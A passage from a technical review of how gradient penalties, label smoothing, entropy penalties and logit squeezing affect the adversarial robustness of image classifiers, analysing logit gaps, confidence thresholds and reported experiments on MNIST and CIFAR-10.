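| 1 | 0.900 | 0.160 | 1.440 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.0095 | 0.771 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.000006 | 0.039 | 128 |

The Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties are proportional to the square of the multiplier, so shrinking the logits always lowers them. As the multiplier grows, the other two penalties rise to a maximum and then fall, because 1 − p eventually shrinks faster than ν grows.

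The maxima are easy to locate. Under rescaling, ν stays proportional to g, so the input-gradient penalty is proportional to (g(1 − p))². Setting its derivative to zero gives

g · p = 1, which holds at g = 1.28 and p = 0.78

The curvature penalty is proportional to g²p(1 − p), and the same step gives

g · (2p − 1) = 2, which holds at g = 2.40 and p = 0.92

Squaring a positive quantity doesn't change where it peaks, so the threshold of 0.92 also applies to CURE's squared form when the logits are linear and the step is short. A network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its logits when its confidence is below these thresholds, but above them it can do so by enlarging its logits, without becoming more robust.

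Guo and colleagues derive the same critical gaps, 1.28 and 2.40, in an appendix. They conclude that almost all training examples have smaller gaps than these, and therefore that both penalties favour a smaller ν. For their fully connected MNIST networks, they report an average gap of roughly 0.001 and a maximum of 1.570. An average gap of 0.001 would mean that p is typically about 0.5003, which is hard to reconcile with networks that had trained to a plateau and reached 99.57% accuracy in the two-class task. The quantity they measured equals the logit gap only if the network has no bias terms, which might explain part of the discrepancy.

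If most training examples have p above 0.92, as is common once a network has fitted its training set, larger logits instead reduce the input-gradient and curvature penalties on most examples.

Cross-entropy also falls as the logits of correctly classified examples grow, so the confidence that training reaches depends on the sum of the loss and the penalty. If training can change only the scale of the logits in the example above, the sum with the cross-Lipschitz penalty is lowest at p = 0.71 when λ is 0.1, and at p = 0.92 when λ is 0.01. The cross-Lipschitz and Jacobian penalties therefore limit confidence even though p does not appear in their formulas. The input-gradient penalty sets no such limit, since both the loss and the penalty approach zero as the logits grow.

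A heavily weighted input-gradient penalty can nevertheless keep confidence low. At λ = 10 in the same example, the sum also has a local minimum near p = 0.51, and training would have to increase the sum to get from there to high confidence. A network trained from scratch could therefore settle at low confidence, while one that is already confident when fine-tuning begins could stay confident and be little affected by the penalty.

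Experiments have produced signs of both effects. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained with the penalty from the start, and their networks tended to give higher probabilities to the classes they did not predict than other networks did. Varga and colleagues found that when they also used weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, increasing the input-gradient penalty raised that sum until the penalty became so strong that accuracy collapsed. Without weight decay, the sum fell. An input-gradient penalty therefore does not always make a trained network more confident, even though at a fixed ν higher confidence always lowers the penalty.

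### Why the choice of loss matters

The loss determines how the logit gradients combine. Let t be the list of target probabilities, which for an ordinary label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Varga and colleagues show that the gradient of cross-entropy is

∇L = Jᵀ(softmax output − t)

Etmann generalises this by writing many such penalties as functions of Jᵀv for some vector v. In the input-gradient penalty, v is the difference between the network's probabilities and the targets, so it shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. In the Jacobian penalty, v selects each logit in turn and does not depend on confidence.

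With more than two classes and an ordinary label, the formula can also be written as a sum over the rival classes:

∇L = Σ pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ∇z_correct)

The loss gradient weights each rival class's gradient difference by that class's probability. In the cat picture, dog had a probability of 0.114 and truck 0.042, so truck's gradient difference gets little more than a third of the weight of dog's, even though truck was the easier error to cause in one version of that example. The terms can also cancel. If two rivals are equally probable and their gradient differences point in opposite directions, the loss gradient is zero even though an attacker could reach either class.

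*ROAD* describes a similar problem in a network with many outputs. A penalty on the gradient of the average logit has no effect when the individual gradients sum to zero, although each logit may still be very sensitive to the input. *ROAD* penalises the full Jacobian instead.

With two classes and a target probability s for the correct class, the input-gradient penalty becomes (p − s)²ν², so changing the target changes which examples the penalty acts on.

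| Target for the correct class | Multiple of ν² at p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary label) | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 (smoothed label) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| 0.5 (certainty sensitivity) | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With a smoothed label, the penalty vanishes when p reaches the target, which is 0.9 in the table. At that point the logit gradients could be arbitrarily steep without adding to the penalty. Above the target the penalty returns, and at p = 0.99 it is 81 times as large as with an ordinary label. The curvature penalty does not vanish at the target, because smoothing the label only shifts the first derivative by a constant and leaves the second derivative at p(1 − p).

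Ross and Doshi-Velez call the penalty in the last row certainty sensitivity. They replace the label with equal probabilities for all classes, so the penalty measures how quickly the prediction moves towards or away from complete uncertainty as the input changes. With two classes, its confidence factor grows from 0 at p = 0.5 towards 0.25 at p = 1. Smaller logits always reduce this penalty, as they do the Jacobian penalty.

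On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the certainty sensitivity penalty gave slightly lower accuracy under FGSM than the ordinary input-gradient penalty. It also sometimes made training unstable, although the ordinary penalty was sometimes more sensitive to the choice of λ. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried soft targets from another network at a temperature of 50, which did about as well as ordinary labels. Using the network's own current probabilities as targets seemed to have no effect. If their code held those targets fixed while differentiating, the softmax output minus t was exactly zero, and so was the penalty. The comparison used only a single-step attack on one dataset, so it cannot settle which target is best.

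Penalising the sensitivity of the probabilities instead of the loss still gives a small penalty at high confidence. For two classes, the Jacobian penalty that Sokolić and colleagues applied to the softmax outputs equals 2p²(1 − p)²ν². At p = 0.99 that is about 0.0002ν², and larger logits lower it once p exceeds 0.82. Varga and colleagues prefer to penalise the logits because softmax makes the gradients used in training small. In their MNIST tests, the exact logit version was more accurate than the softmax version, at 97.76% against 97.63%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

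The input-gradient penalty remains in use under various names. *RobustVLA* (2025) applies it to models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The paper uses the name Jacobian regularization for a penalty on the squared gradient norm of an action's log-probability. It uses the log-probability because its gradient is never smaller than the probability's. In a two-class classifier, the two gradient norms are (1 − p)ν and p(1 − p)ν, where ν is the gradient norm of the difference between the logits. They are nearly equal at high confidence, and both approach zero as p approaches 1. The method also caps the penalty on each example. Above the cap the penalty is constant, so it no longer pushes training to reduce that example's gradient.

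### Whether the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties are equivalent

The Jacobian penalty includes everything in the cross-Lipschitz penalty and adds one more term. If a and b are the two logits' gradients, expanding the squares gives

μ² = ν²/2 + ‖a + b‖²/2

The extra term measures how much the two logits move together. This shared movement cannot change the prediction, so it is unnecessary. Guo and colleagues conjecture that the two penalties are equivalent in practice, and they prove it for two classes when training adjusts only the final layer.

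For two-class networks, the lowest achievable value of L + λμ² is the same as that of L + λν²/2, even when every layer is free to change. In any such network, one can replace the final-layer weights for the first logit with half the difference between the two sets of weights (first minus second), replace those for the second logit with the negative of that, and do the same with the biases. The logit gap stays the same at every input, so the loss and ν do too, but the two logit gradients now sum to zero and μ² falls to ν²/2. Any network that reaches the minimum under one penalty therefore has a counterpart with identical predictions that reaches it under the other.

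Actual training may still give different results, because it rarely finds the best possible network and often includes other penalties, such as weight decay. The penalty weights also need adjusting when there are more than two classes. Subtracting the average logit from every logit removes the shared movement, and then μ² = (K/2)Ω, so with ten classes a Jacobian penalty of weight λ corresponds to a cross-Lipschitz penalty of weight 5λ.

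The same identity lets us calculate the cross-Lipschitz penalty from the Jacobian penalty's K gradients and their total, so it doesn't need any additional backward passes. Jakubovitz and Giryes, however, regard it as more computationally demanding than the Jacobian penalty because it has K(K − 1)/2 pairs of classes rather than K gradients.

### Experiments that compare the penalties

Jakubovitz and Giryes found clear differences between the penalties. They used DeepFool to look for the smallest perturbation that changed each prediction, and divided its l2 length by that of the image. The table gives the average ratios. For all the penalised MNIST networks, they applied the penalty in a second phase of training.

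| Penalty | MNIST accuracy | MNIST perturbation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08% | 20.7% | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Input-gradient | 99.44% | 24.0% | 88.56% | 1.43% |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 98.91% | 30.0% | 88.91% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian | 98.44% | 34.2% | 89.16% | 3.42% |

The weak result for the input-gradient penalty would be expected if the networks were already confident when the second phase began. The gap between the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties seems to be evidence against their equivalence, but it may reflect how strongly each was weighted. Jakubovitz and Giryes's formula for the cross-Lipschitz penalty does not divide by K², and their training loss uses the square root of the summed Jacobian penalty, so equal values of λ would not mean equal strength. On MNIST the Jacobian penalty also reduced accuracy more, which is consistent with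 a stronger setting. On CIFAR-10 it had both the highest accuracy and the largest perturbations, which is harder to explain by a stronger setting alone.

Guo and colleagues designed their main experiment to match the two-class theory, so networks had to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST. They trained a fully connected network, LeNet-300-100, and a small convolutional one, LeNet-5, each from ten different starting points. The ordinary networks classified 99.57% and 99.86% of unaltered images correctly. PGD with an l∞ limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 7.84% and 35.10%.

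They then fine-tuned the networks with each penalty at eight weights, from 0.0001 to 1.6, attacked them with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and averaged the results over the ten runs. The Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties gave similar robustness at almost every weight. The curvature penalty did best once its weight was reasonably large, and its advantage extended beyond attacks that use cross-entropy. This matters because larger logits can weaken FGSM and PGD without moving the decision boundary, whereas DeepFool uses differences between logits.

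The team repeated the two-class comparison on CIFAR-10 with three deeper kinds of network and reported similar behaviour for the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties. They also compared the two penalties on all ten classes of both datasets and again found similar results, although they describe the equivalence there as only vague. A fivefold difference in effective weight could easily obscure such a comparison, since most of the weights they tried on CIFAR-10 were a factor of ten apart.

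The evidence for the curvature penalty is weaker than the curves make it look. The same λ gives the penalties different strengths, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25 and the curvature penalty is therefore at most half as large as the cross-Lipschitz penalty on the same network. Guo and colleagues also found that the curvature penalty remained stable at weights where some of the other penalties risked numerical failure during training. They did not search for the best weight for each network, so the curvature penalty may have performed better partly because it could be given a larger weight. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from their own, which is that the penalty treats confident predictions better.

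They left the curvature penalty out of the ten-class tests because computing it there seemed to require approximations. The ten-class evidence for it therefore comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose CURE penalty uses such an approximation. Their tests did not include the Jacobian or cross-Lipschitz penalties. Guo and colleagues did not use AutoAttack either.

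## Penalties on the output: label smoothing, entropy penalties and logit squeezing

Label smoothing, entropy penalties and logit squeezing act directly on confidence, without using the input gradient, whereas sensitivity penalties change confidence only as a side effect. A network can reduce all three output penalties by shrinking its final-layer weights, which doesn't move any decision boundary. These penalties can therefore make the network more robust only if training also changes it in some other way.

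### How each penalty acts on the logits

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing to reduce overfitting. Label smoothing replaces the ordinary label with these targets:

1 − α + α/K for the correct class, and α/K for each other class

Here K is the number of classes and α is the strength of the smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite the smoothed loss in terms of the logit gaps gⱼ:

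loss = −log p + (α/K) Σ gⱼ

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises the sum of the gaps. The derivative of the loss with respect to gⱼ is α/K − pⱼ, so training widens the gap to a rival class when that class's probability is above α/K and narrows it when it is below.

The entropy penalty rewards spread-out probabilities. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, train with

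loss = −log p − βH, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy H is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely. Its derivative with respect to logit k is pₖ(−log pₖ − H).

Label smoothing and the entropy penalty both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the network's output is from equal probabilities, but in opposite directions. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) shows that the label-smoothing version goes to infinity as any class's probability approaches zero, while the entropy version stays finite. With two classes, raising one class's probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 increases the label-smoothing version from 1.61 to 3.91 and the entropy version only from 0.64 to 0.69.

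Logit squeezing limits the size of the logits. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow trained networks to give similar logits to random pairs of unaltered images, and were surprised by how well this worked. They suspected that the benefit came from smaller logits, so they penalised the norm of the logits directly. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that even pairing each image with its adversarial version works mainly by making the logits smaller.

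Shafahi and colleagues use a logit-squeezing penalty equal to β times the square root of the sum of all squared logits in a training batch. Its gradient is proportional to the logits, so training pulls every logit towards zero. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes this penalty but not the predicted probabilities. It also leaves label smoothing and the entropy penalty unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

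The table compares how strongly each penalty narrows the logit gap in the two-class case, measured by the size of the term's derivative with respect to the gap. For logit squeezing, we use the squared norm, which is easier to analyse, and assume the logits sum to zero.

| Term in the loss | Effect on the gap | At p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 | At p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | widens | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
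| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | narrows | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 1 | narrows | 0.198 | 0.045 | 0.0009 |
| Squared logit squeezing, β = 0.01 | narrows | 0.022 | 0.046 | 0.092 |

Label smoothing exerts a constant pull on the logit gap, logit squeezing exerts one that grows with the gap, and the entropy penalty exerts one that fades at high confidence. *The Devil is in the Margin* (Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2021) treats label smoothing and the entropy penalty as approximations of the same linear penalty on logit gaps. This describes label smoothing well, and the paper's proof covers the divergence that label smoothing uses, but it describes the entropy penalty poorly once the network is confident.

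### Where the logit gap settles

Ordinary cross-entropy has no finite optimum, but each of the three penalties creates one, at the gap where its pull balances the push from cross-entropy. For label smoothing, this happens when the network's probabilities equal the targets, and every gap is then

log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With ten classes, this optimum is log 91, or 4.51, at α = 0.1 and 0.75 at α = 0.9. Fu and colleagues measured the approximate range of the logits in networks trained with different amounts of smoothing. The table lists some of their ranges beside the optimum for ten classes.

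| α | Target for p | Optimal gap | Measured logit range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no finite value | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 1.67 | −0.20 to 1.6 | 1.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

Each range is at most about 12% wider than the optimal gap. Some excess is natural, because a range covers many images and they don't all reach the target exactly. The ends of the ranges also fit the formula. If the logits sum to zero, it gives 4.06 and −0.45 for α = 0.1, and 0.67 and −0.07 for α = 0.9.

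*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports similar agreement with theory for ResNet-50-D. With label smoothing, the gap between the largest output and the average of the others centred on the theoretical value and had fewer extreme values than without smoothing.

Label smoothing also equalizes the gaps to all the rival classes. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that it packs the training images of each class into a tight cluster and almost erases information about which other classes an image resembles. *Label Smoothing++* (2025) found that label smoothing placed the class clusters at equal distances from one another on a dataset of clothing images.

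For the entropy penalty, the optimum also gives all rival classes the same probability, and the gap satisfies g · p = 1/β. Pereyra and colleagues found that the best β was 1 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the optimum is then p = 0.48 and p = 0.9996 respectively. The best smoothing strength was 0.1 on both datasets, which gives a target of 0.91. Yet the two penalties gave similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.77% with the entropy penalty, 6.89% with label smoothing and 7.04% for the same network with neither. Evidently, good accuracy on new images does not require a very precise level of confidence.

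For ten classes, squared logit squeezing with β = 0.01 has its optimum at a logit gap of 4.60 and p = 0.92, which is almost the same as the optimum for label smoothing with α = 0.1.

Liu and colleagues propose setting the gap directly. Their penalty is zero until a gap exceeds a margin m, and then grows in proportion to the excess. They fix its weight at 0.1, which puts the optimal gap at exactly m when there are ten classes.

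Dividing an ordinary network's logits by a suitable number could also produce any of these gaps on average, without moving a decision boundary. But it usually can't bring every example to the target gap, because some examples start with much wider gaps than others. Training has to change the network's decision function to make the gaps more similar.

### How logit penalties change the direction of a linear classifier

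A linear two-class model shows this most clearly. Its logit gap is w · x, where w is the weight vector, so the length of w sets the confidence and its direction sets the decision boundary. (The boundary passes through the origin here, because the model has no bias term.)

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, without a penalty, the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin separator when a linear boundary can separate the classes. This separator is the boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training example. The length of w grows without limit, while its direction converges very slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly an increase in length with a slow rotation. Training with ordinary cross-entropy therefore eventually maximises the smallest l2 distance between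 a training example and the boundary, which is a form of worst-case robustness.

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, show that a logit penalty changes this goal. Their loss for each example is

(1 − α) × cross-entropy + α f(z)

where z is the logit gap and f is convex and symmetric around zero. Label smoothing is one case and squared logit squeezing is another. The loss has its minimum at a finite target z*. One weight vector generally can't place every example at z*, so training gathers the gaps around it as tightly as it can.

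The argument separates direction from length. Multiplying w by a constant multiplies the mean of the gaps and their standard deviation by the same constant, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean depends only on direction. If the data are Gaussian, the gaps are Gaussian too, and the average loss depends only on their mean and standard deviation. At any fixed mean, a convex loss rises as the gaps spread out. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest ratio, and the length then moves the mean close to the target. Classical statistics gives this direction as Fisher's linear discriminant:

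w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

Here μ is the mean of the examples after reversing the sign of those in the negative class, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The same result holds for any data if the loss is quadratic in z, which is approximately true when the gaps are close to the target.

The formula for the direction contains neither α nor f, so any positive α gives Fisher's direction in these cases, while α = 0 gives the maximum-margin direction if the data are separable. Beck and colleagues tested how well this holds for data with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The optimal direction changed abruptly between α = 0 and small positive values, then changed little as α increased further, especially when the data were close to Gaussian. The length of w kept changing with α. Changing the loss did noticeably change the direction in an example constructed to be difficult, with three data points and a loss far from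 quadratic.

They also trained a linear classifier on fixed features from a ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 images of planes and cats. Accuracy jumped when they introduced the penalty and then levelled off as they strengthened it. Meister and colleagues' results on machine translation fit the same pattern. In one German-to-English test, the quality score rose from 35.7 without a penalty to 37.2 with label smoothing and 37.5 with the entropy penalty, each tuned for strength.

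The abrupt change is in the solution that training eventually reaches, and reaching it can take a long time. In some of Beck and colleagues' simulations, a weakly penalised model at first fitted the training data much like an unpenalised one and only later moved towards the better direction. This delay grew without limit as α approached zero. A very weak penalty may therefore have little effect on the boundary in a training run of ordinary length.

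The theorem also doesn't cover every confidence penalty. With two classes, the entropy penalty stops being convex in the logit gap once p exceeds about 0.82, because its gradient then shrinks as the gap grows. Shafahi and colleagues' form of logit squeezing takes one norm over a whole batch, so it isn't a sum of per-example losses. Both penalties may still cluster the gaps, but that would need a separate proof.

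### Whether the new boundary is farther from the data

Beck and colleagues show that a confidence penalty can move the decision boundary, not just rescale the logits, even in a linear model. They studied accuracy on new data and tolerance of random noise, but not of worst-case perturbations. Moving away from the maximum-margin direction can reduce the distance to the nearest error.

A small example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the positive class has examples at (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the negative class has their mirror images at (−1, 0) and (−3, −1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which puts the examples at distances of 1 and 3 from the boundary. A logit penalty favours the direction (1, −2) because it gives all four examples the same gap, but this puts them all at a distance of only 0.447. The penalty equalises the gaps mainly by bringing the boundary closer to the distant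 examples, and it also more than halves the smallest distance. This happens at every positive α, since each example can reach its target exactly.

Fisher's direction can also be a poor choice when the data are Gaussian and plentiful. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, worked out the linear classifier with the highest accuracy under an l∞ attack. For independent Gaussian features with means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ, its weights are

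wⱼ ∝ sign(μⱼ) × max(0, |μⱼ| − ε) / σⱼ²

At ε = 0 this is Fisher's direction. At larger ε, the classifier ignores every feature whose mean an attacker can cancel. Suppose one feature has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean and standard deviation of 0.1. Fisher's rule gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first because it varies less. An attacker with a limit of 0.1 can cancel the second feature's mean, so the classifier ignores that feature.

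| Weights on the two features | Accuracy, unaltered inputs | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's direction (1, 10) | 92.1% | 73.8% |
| Most robust direction (1, 0) | 84.1% | 81.6% |

A logit penalty of any strength would lead to the first row, and so would ordinary cross-entropy with enough data, because these two classes overlap.

The penalty should also help against an attacker in some cases. When training examples are scarce, the maximum-margin direction can fit chance patterns in the training set, so a wide margin on those examples is weak evidence of a wide margin on new inputs. Beck and colleagues analyse data in which one direction separates the classes perfectly and all the others contain only noise. With a logit penalty, a linear classifier recovers that direction exactly if there are more training examples than input dimensions. Without one, it needs about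 twice as many examples as dimensions. Between those two thresholds, the penalised boundary is as far from every new input as a correct boundary can reliably be, while the unpenalised classifier still makes errors.

Deep networks learn their features and their final layer together, but Beck and colleagues' test used fixed image features, and they name training the whole network as the main open problem. A confidence penalty might lead a deep network to learn features that change less with the input, or features that are just as sensitive but produce smaller logits.

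### Adversarial label smoothing and the gradient gap

Goibert and Dohmatob argue that label smoothing reduces sensitivity to the input. They also propose three variants, which differ in how they redistribute the probability taken from the correct class. In each case, the smoothed loss equals ordinary cross-entropy plus α times either a logit gap or an average of several gaps.

| Variant | Class that receives the probability α | Gap that the loss penalises |
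|---|---|---|
| Standard | all wrong classes equally | average gap |
| Adversarial | the class with the smallest logit | largest gap |
| Boltzmann | wrong classes, favouring small logits | weighted average gap |
| Second-best | the most probable wrong class | smallest gap |

"Adversarial" here refers to the choice of label, which gives the highest loss for a given α. The method doesn't alter the input and adds almost no training time. For a single example, it has the same optimum as the standard version, where p is 1 − α and the wrong classes share the rest equally. With ten classes and α = 0.1, every gap is then 4.39. Second-best smoothing has a target gap of 2.20 to the strongest rival and doesn't limit the others.

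Their argument about sensitivity uses a linear approximation of the attack. They write that an l∞ attack succeeds when ε is at least 1/‖w‖₁, where w is now the difference between two logit gradients, and conclude that smoothing improves robustness by shrinking this difference. But the numerator should be the logit gap, not 1, and smoothing shrinks that gap too. If smoothing only halved all the logits, their formula would give twice the robustness even though no decision boundary had moved.

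Shafahi and colleagues kept the logit gap in the formula and measured both it and the gradient gap on MNIST. Label smoothing alone reduced the gradient gap, but it shrank the logit gap so much that robustness fell slightly. Robustness improved substantially only after they added random noise to the training images.

Goibert and Dohmatob also suggest that smoothing places the boundary nearer the middle between two classes, much as a maximum-margin method does. This conflicts with the theory for linear models on separable data, where ordinary cross-entropy already tends towards the maximum margin and smoothing leads away from it.

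Their supporting experiment used Gaussian data with 10 or 100 features, for which the most accurate classifier on unaltered inputs weights all features equally. The classifier trained with adversarial label smoothing gave more weight to the more informative features and did better under attack. But with two classes, the adversarial version's loss is convex and has a finite minimum, so Beck and colleagues' later theorem implies that this classifier would also weight all features equally if it had unlimited data and complete training. Its advantage must therefore have come from limited data or incomplete training, not from the loss itself.

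Goibert and Dohmatob report that smoothing was always more robust than ordinary training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and often competitive with adversarial training that used three PGD steps. The gains were sometimes tiny. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, the best smoothed model had 16.0% accuracy under FGSM at a limit of 0.05, compared with 10% for random guessing. They acknowledge in a footnote that the Carlini–Wagner attack would have broken the models in two of the larger test set-ups with more iterations. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had already raised a similar concern about logit squeezing in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, concluding that it made adversarial examples harder to find without making the network more robust.

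## Can confidence penalties replace adversarial training?

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed replacing adversarial training with label smoothing and logit squeezing, combined with random noise in the training images, to reduce computation. The noise was essential, at least on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, their best networks were more accurate than an adversarially trained one under a 20-step PGD attack, but this advantage disappeared when the attack ran for more steps.

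### The argument and its weak step

The argument begins with the approximate formula for an image's distance from the decision boundary:

1. The distance is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap.
2. Adversarial training shrinks both gaps, but it shrinks the gradient gap much more, so the distance grows.
3. Adversarial training seems unable to shrink the gradient gap without shrinking the logit gap too, so the two may be linked.
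4. Label smoothing and logit squeezing shrink the logit gap directly, so they should shrink the gradient gap as well.

Good evidence supports the second step. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that adversarial training narrows the gap between the two largest logits. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which favours less certain predictions when a network makes more errors, as it does on attacked images.

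The fourth step was posed as a question for experiments to answer. It doesn't follow from the third, because the link between the logit gap and the gradient gap works mainly in the other direction. If the logit gap falls by at most M per unit of distance, it can't be larger than M times the distance to the boundary. Small gradient gaps all the way to the boundary therefore force the logit gap to be small. But a small logit gap doesn't limit the gradients, since the logit gap could be only 1 at an image and still fall below zero a tiny distance away.

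Even if a penalty did shrink the gradient gap, it would increase the distance to the decision boundary only if it shrank the logit gap by a smaller proportion. Rescaling the logits changes both gaps by the same factor, so the distance stays the same.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether small logits are enough for robustness. They passed each logit through tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, and multiplied the result by a constant. This kept the final logits small, but the CIFAR-10 networks remained vulnerable when the values going into tanh were large. Tanh preserves the order of its inputs, so applying it doesn't change which logit is largest or move the decision boundary.

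In Seguin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, attacks were least likely to succeed on images with wide logit gaps. These networks were also confident about different images than ordinary networks were. When the team ranked the test images of each class by confidence, an average of 11.8% of images had very different ranks in the two kinds of network, compared with about 1.1% between two adversarially trained networks. A penalty that lowers confidence on every image doesn't reproduce this pattern.

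Training on outputs alone can produce some robustness. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks on unaltered images to match the logits of an adversarially trained network, and much of its robustness carried over. But small changes to the target logits could reduce or remove this robustness. One change they tested replaced the logits of the less likely classes with their average. This resembles label smoothing, which gives all the wrong classes equal targets. They concluded that simple logit penalties were unlikely to make networks robust.

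### What noise and penalties each contribute on MNIST

Shafahi and colleagues trained three networks on MNIST with label smoothing of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95 and no noise. All three classified more than 99% of unaltered test images correctly but had 0.00% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with an l∞ limit of 0.3.

Logit squeezing without noise also scored 0.00%, but this is weaker evidence. That network classified only 64.14% of unaltered images correctly, so its training had largely failed.

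The team then added Gaussian noise to the training images, with standard deviation σ measured on the pixel scale of 0 to 1. They attacked each network once using cross-entropy and once using the Carlini–Wagner margin loss. The table gives the lower of the two accuracies for networks trained for 400,000 steps.

| Noise σ | No penalty | Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | Logit squeezing, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
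| 0 | not reported | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.3 | 1.06% | 70.97% | 76.08% |
| 0.5 | 11.75% | 76.81% | 78.36% |
| 0.7 | 13.68% | 66.34% | not reported |

Noise and label smoothing each achieved little alone, but together they reached 77% accuracy with noise at σ = 0.5. The best result came from label smoothing of 0.95, noise at σ = 0.3 and much longer training. Accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 60.70% after 100,000 steps to 74.02% after 400,000 and 83.60% after 2 million. The adversarially trained network reached 93.20%.

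The results differed for black-box attacks, where noise accounted for essentially all of the robustness. The team created adversarial images on an ordinary network and tested them on the others. Under black-box PGD, noise alone at σ = 0.5 gave 89.71% accuracy, and adding label smoothing of 0.2 gave 89.50%. Label smoothing without noise gave only 29.33%.

### Why noise and confidence penalties might work together

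Shafahi and colleagues propose two roles for the noise. First, it changes how the penalty affects the gradients. With label smoothing and noise together, the logit gradients became smaller and better aligned with one another.

With logit squeezing and noise, the gradients shrank but the logit gap grew. This doesn't fit the original argument that robustness would come from narrowing the gap.

The second role of noise is to extend the penalty's effect to the inputs around the training images. Without noise, training applies the penalty only at the training images, and adversarial images lie slightly away from them.

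The team found that these two roles can conflict, because less noise worked better against FGSM while more noise worked better against iterative attacks. For example, with label smoothing of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, raising σ from 20 to 30 (on a 0–255 scale) lowered accuracy under FGSM from 75.10% to 71.93% but raised it under PGD from 31.27% to 38.26%. The large difference in accuracy between the two attacks also suggests that the loss was far from linear near the images. If so, high accuracy under FGSM is weak evidence that the decision boundary is far away.

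An older result about logistic regression suggests a more specific explanation. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that adding Gaussian noise to the inputs has approximately the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss. For each example, in the notation used here, that penalty is

½σ²ν²p(1 − p)

This is the two-class curvature penalty multiplied by σ²/2, so training can again reduce it by raising confidence instead of lowering the gradient gap ν. In the earlier example with p = 0.9 and ν = 4, multiplying all the logits by four removes about 97% of the penalty without moving the decision boundary. The actual effect of noise falls by less, because the approximation tends to underestimate it for very confident predictions.

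A confidence penalty discourages training from reducing the noise term by widening the logit gap. If the penalty holds the gap near a target, training can reduce the term only by lowering ν, which moves the boundary away from the image. Label smoothing doesn't weaken the noise term, because the term doesn't depend on the labels, as Wager and colleagues showed.

This would explain why noise and label smoothing work better together than separately. It also fits Shafahi and colleagues' measurements on MNIST, where noise alone mostly widened the logit gap and reduced the gradient gap only slightly. But neither paper makes this connection, and the explanation fits logit squeezing less well because the logit gap grew with logit squeezing.

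The explanation also relies on the logits being linear, and in a deep network random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 30 typically has an l2 length of about 6.5, while the longest perturbation allowed by the 8/255 limit has a length of 1.74. But the noise is spread over 3,072 pixel values, so it typically moves the image only about 0.12 in any particular direction. An attack can move the image 1.74 in a single direction, almost 15 times as far. Training with noise therefore almost never exposes the network to inputs that far away in the direction an attacker would choose.

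### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments were the main evidence that penalties could replace adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues trained wide networks with strong penalties and noise, then compared them with the adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows some of the best results. Every network in it except the adversarially trained one was trained for 160,000 steps.

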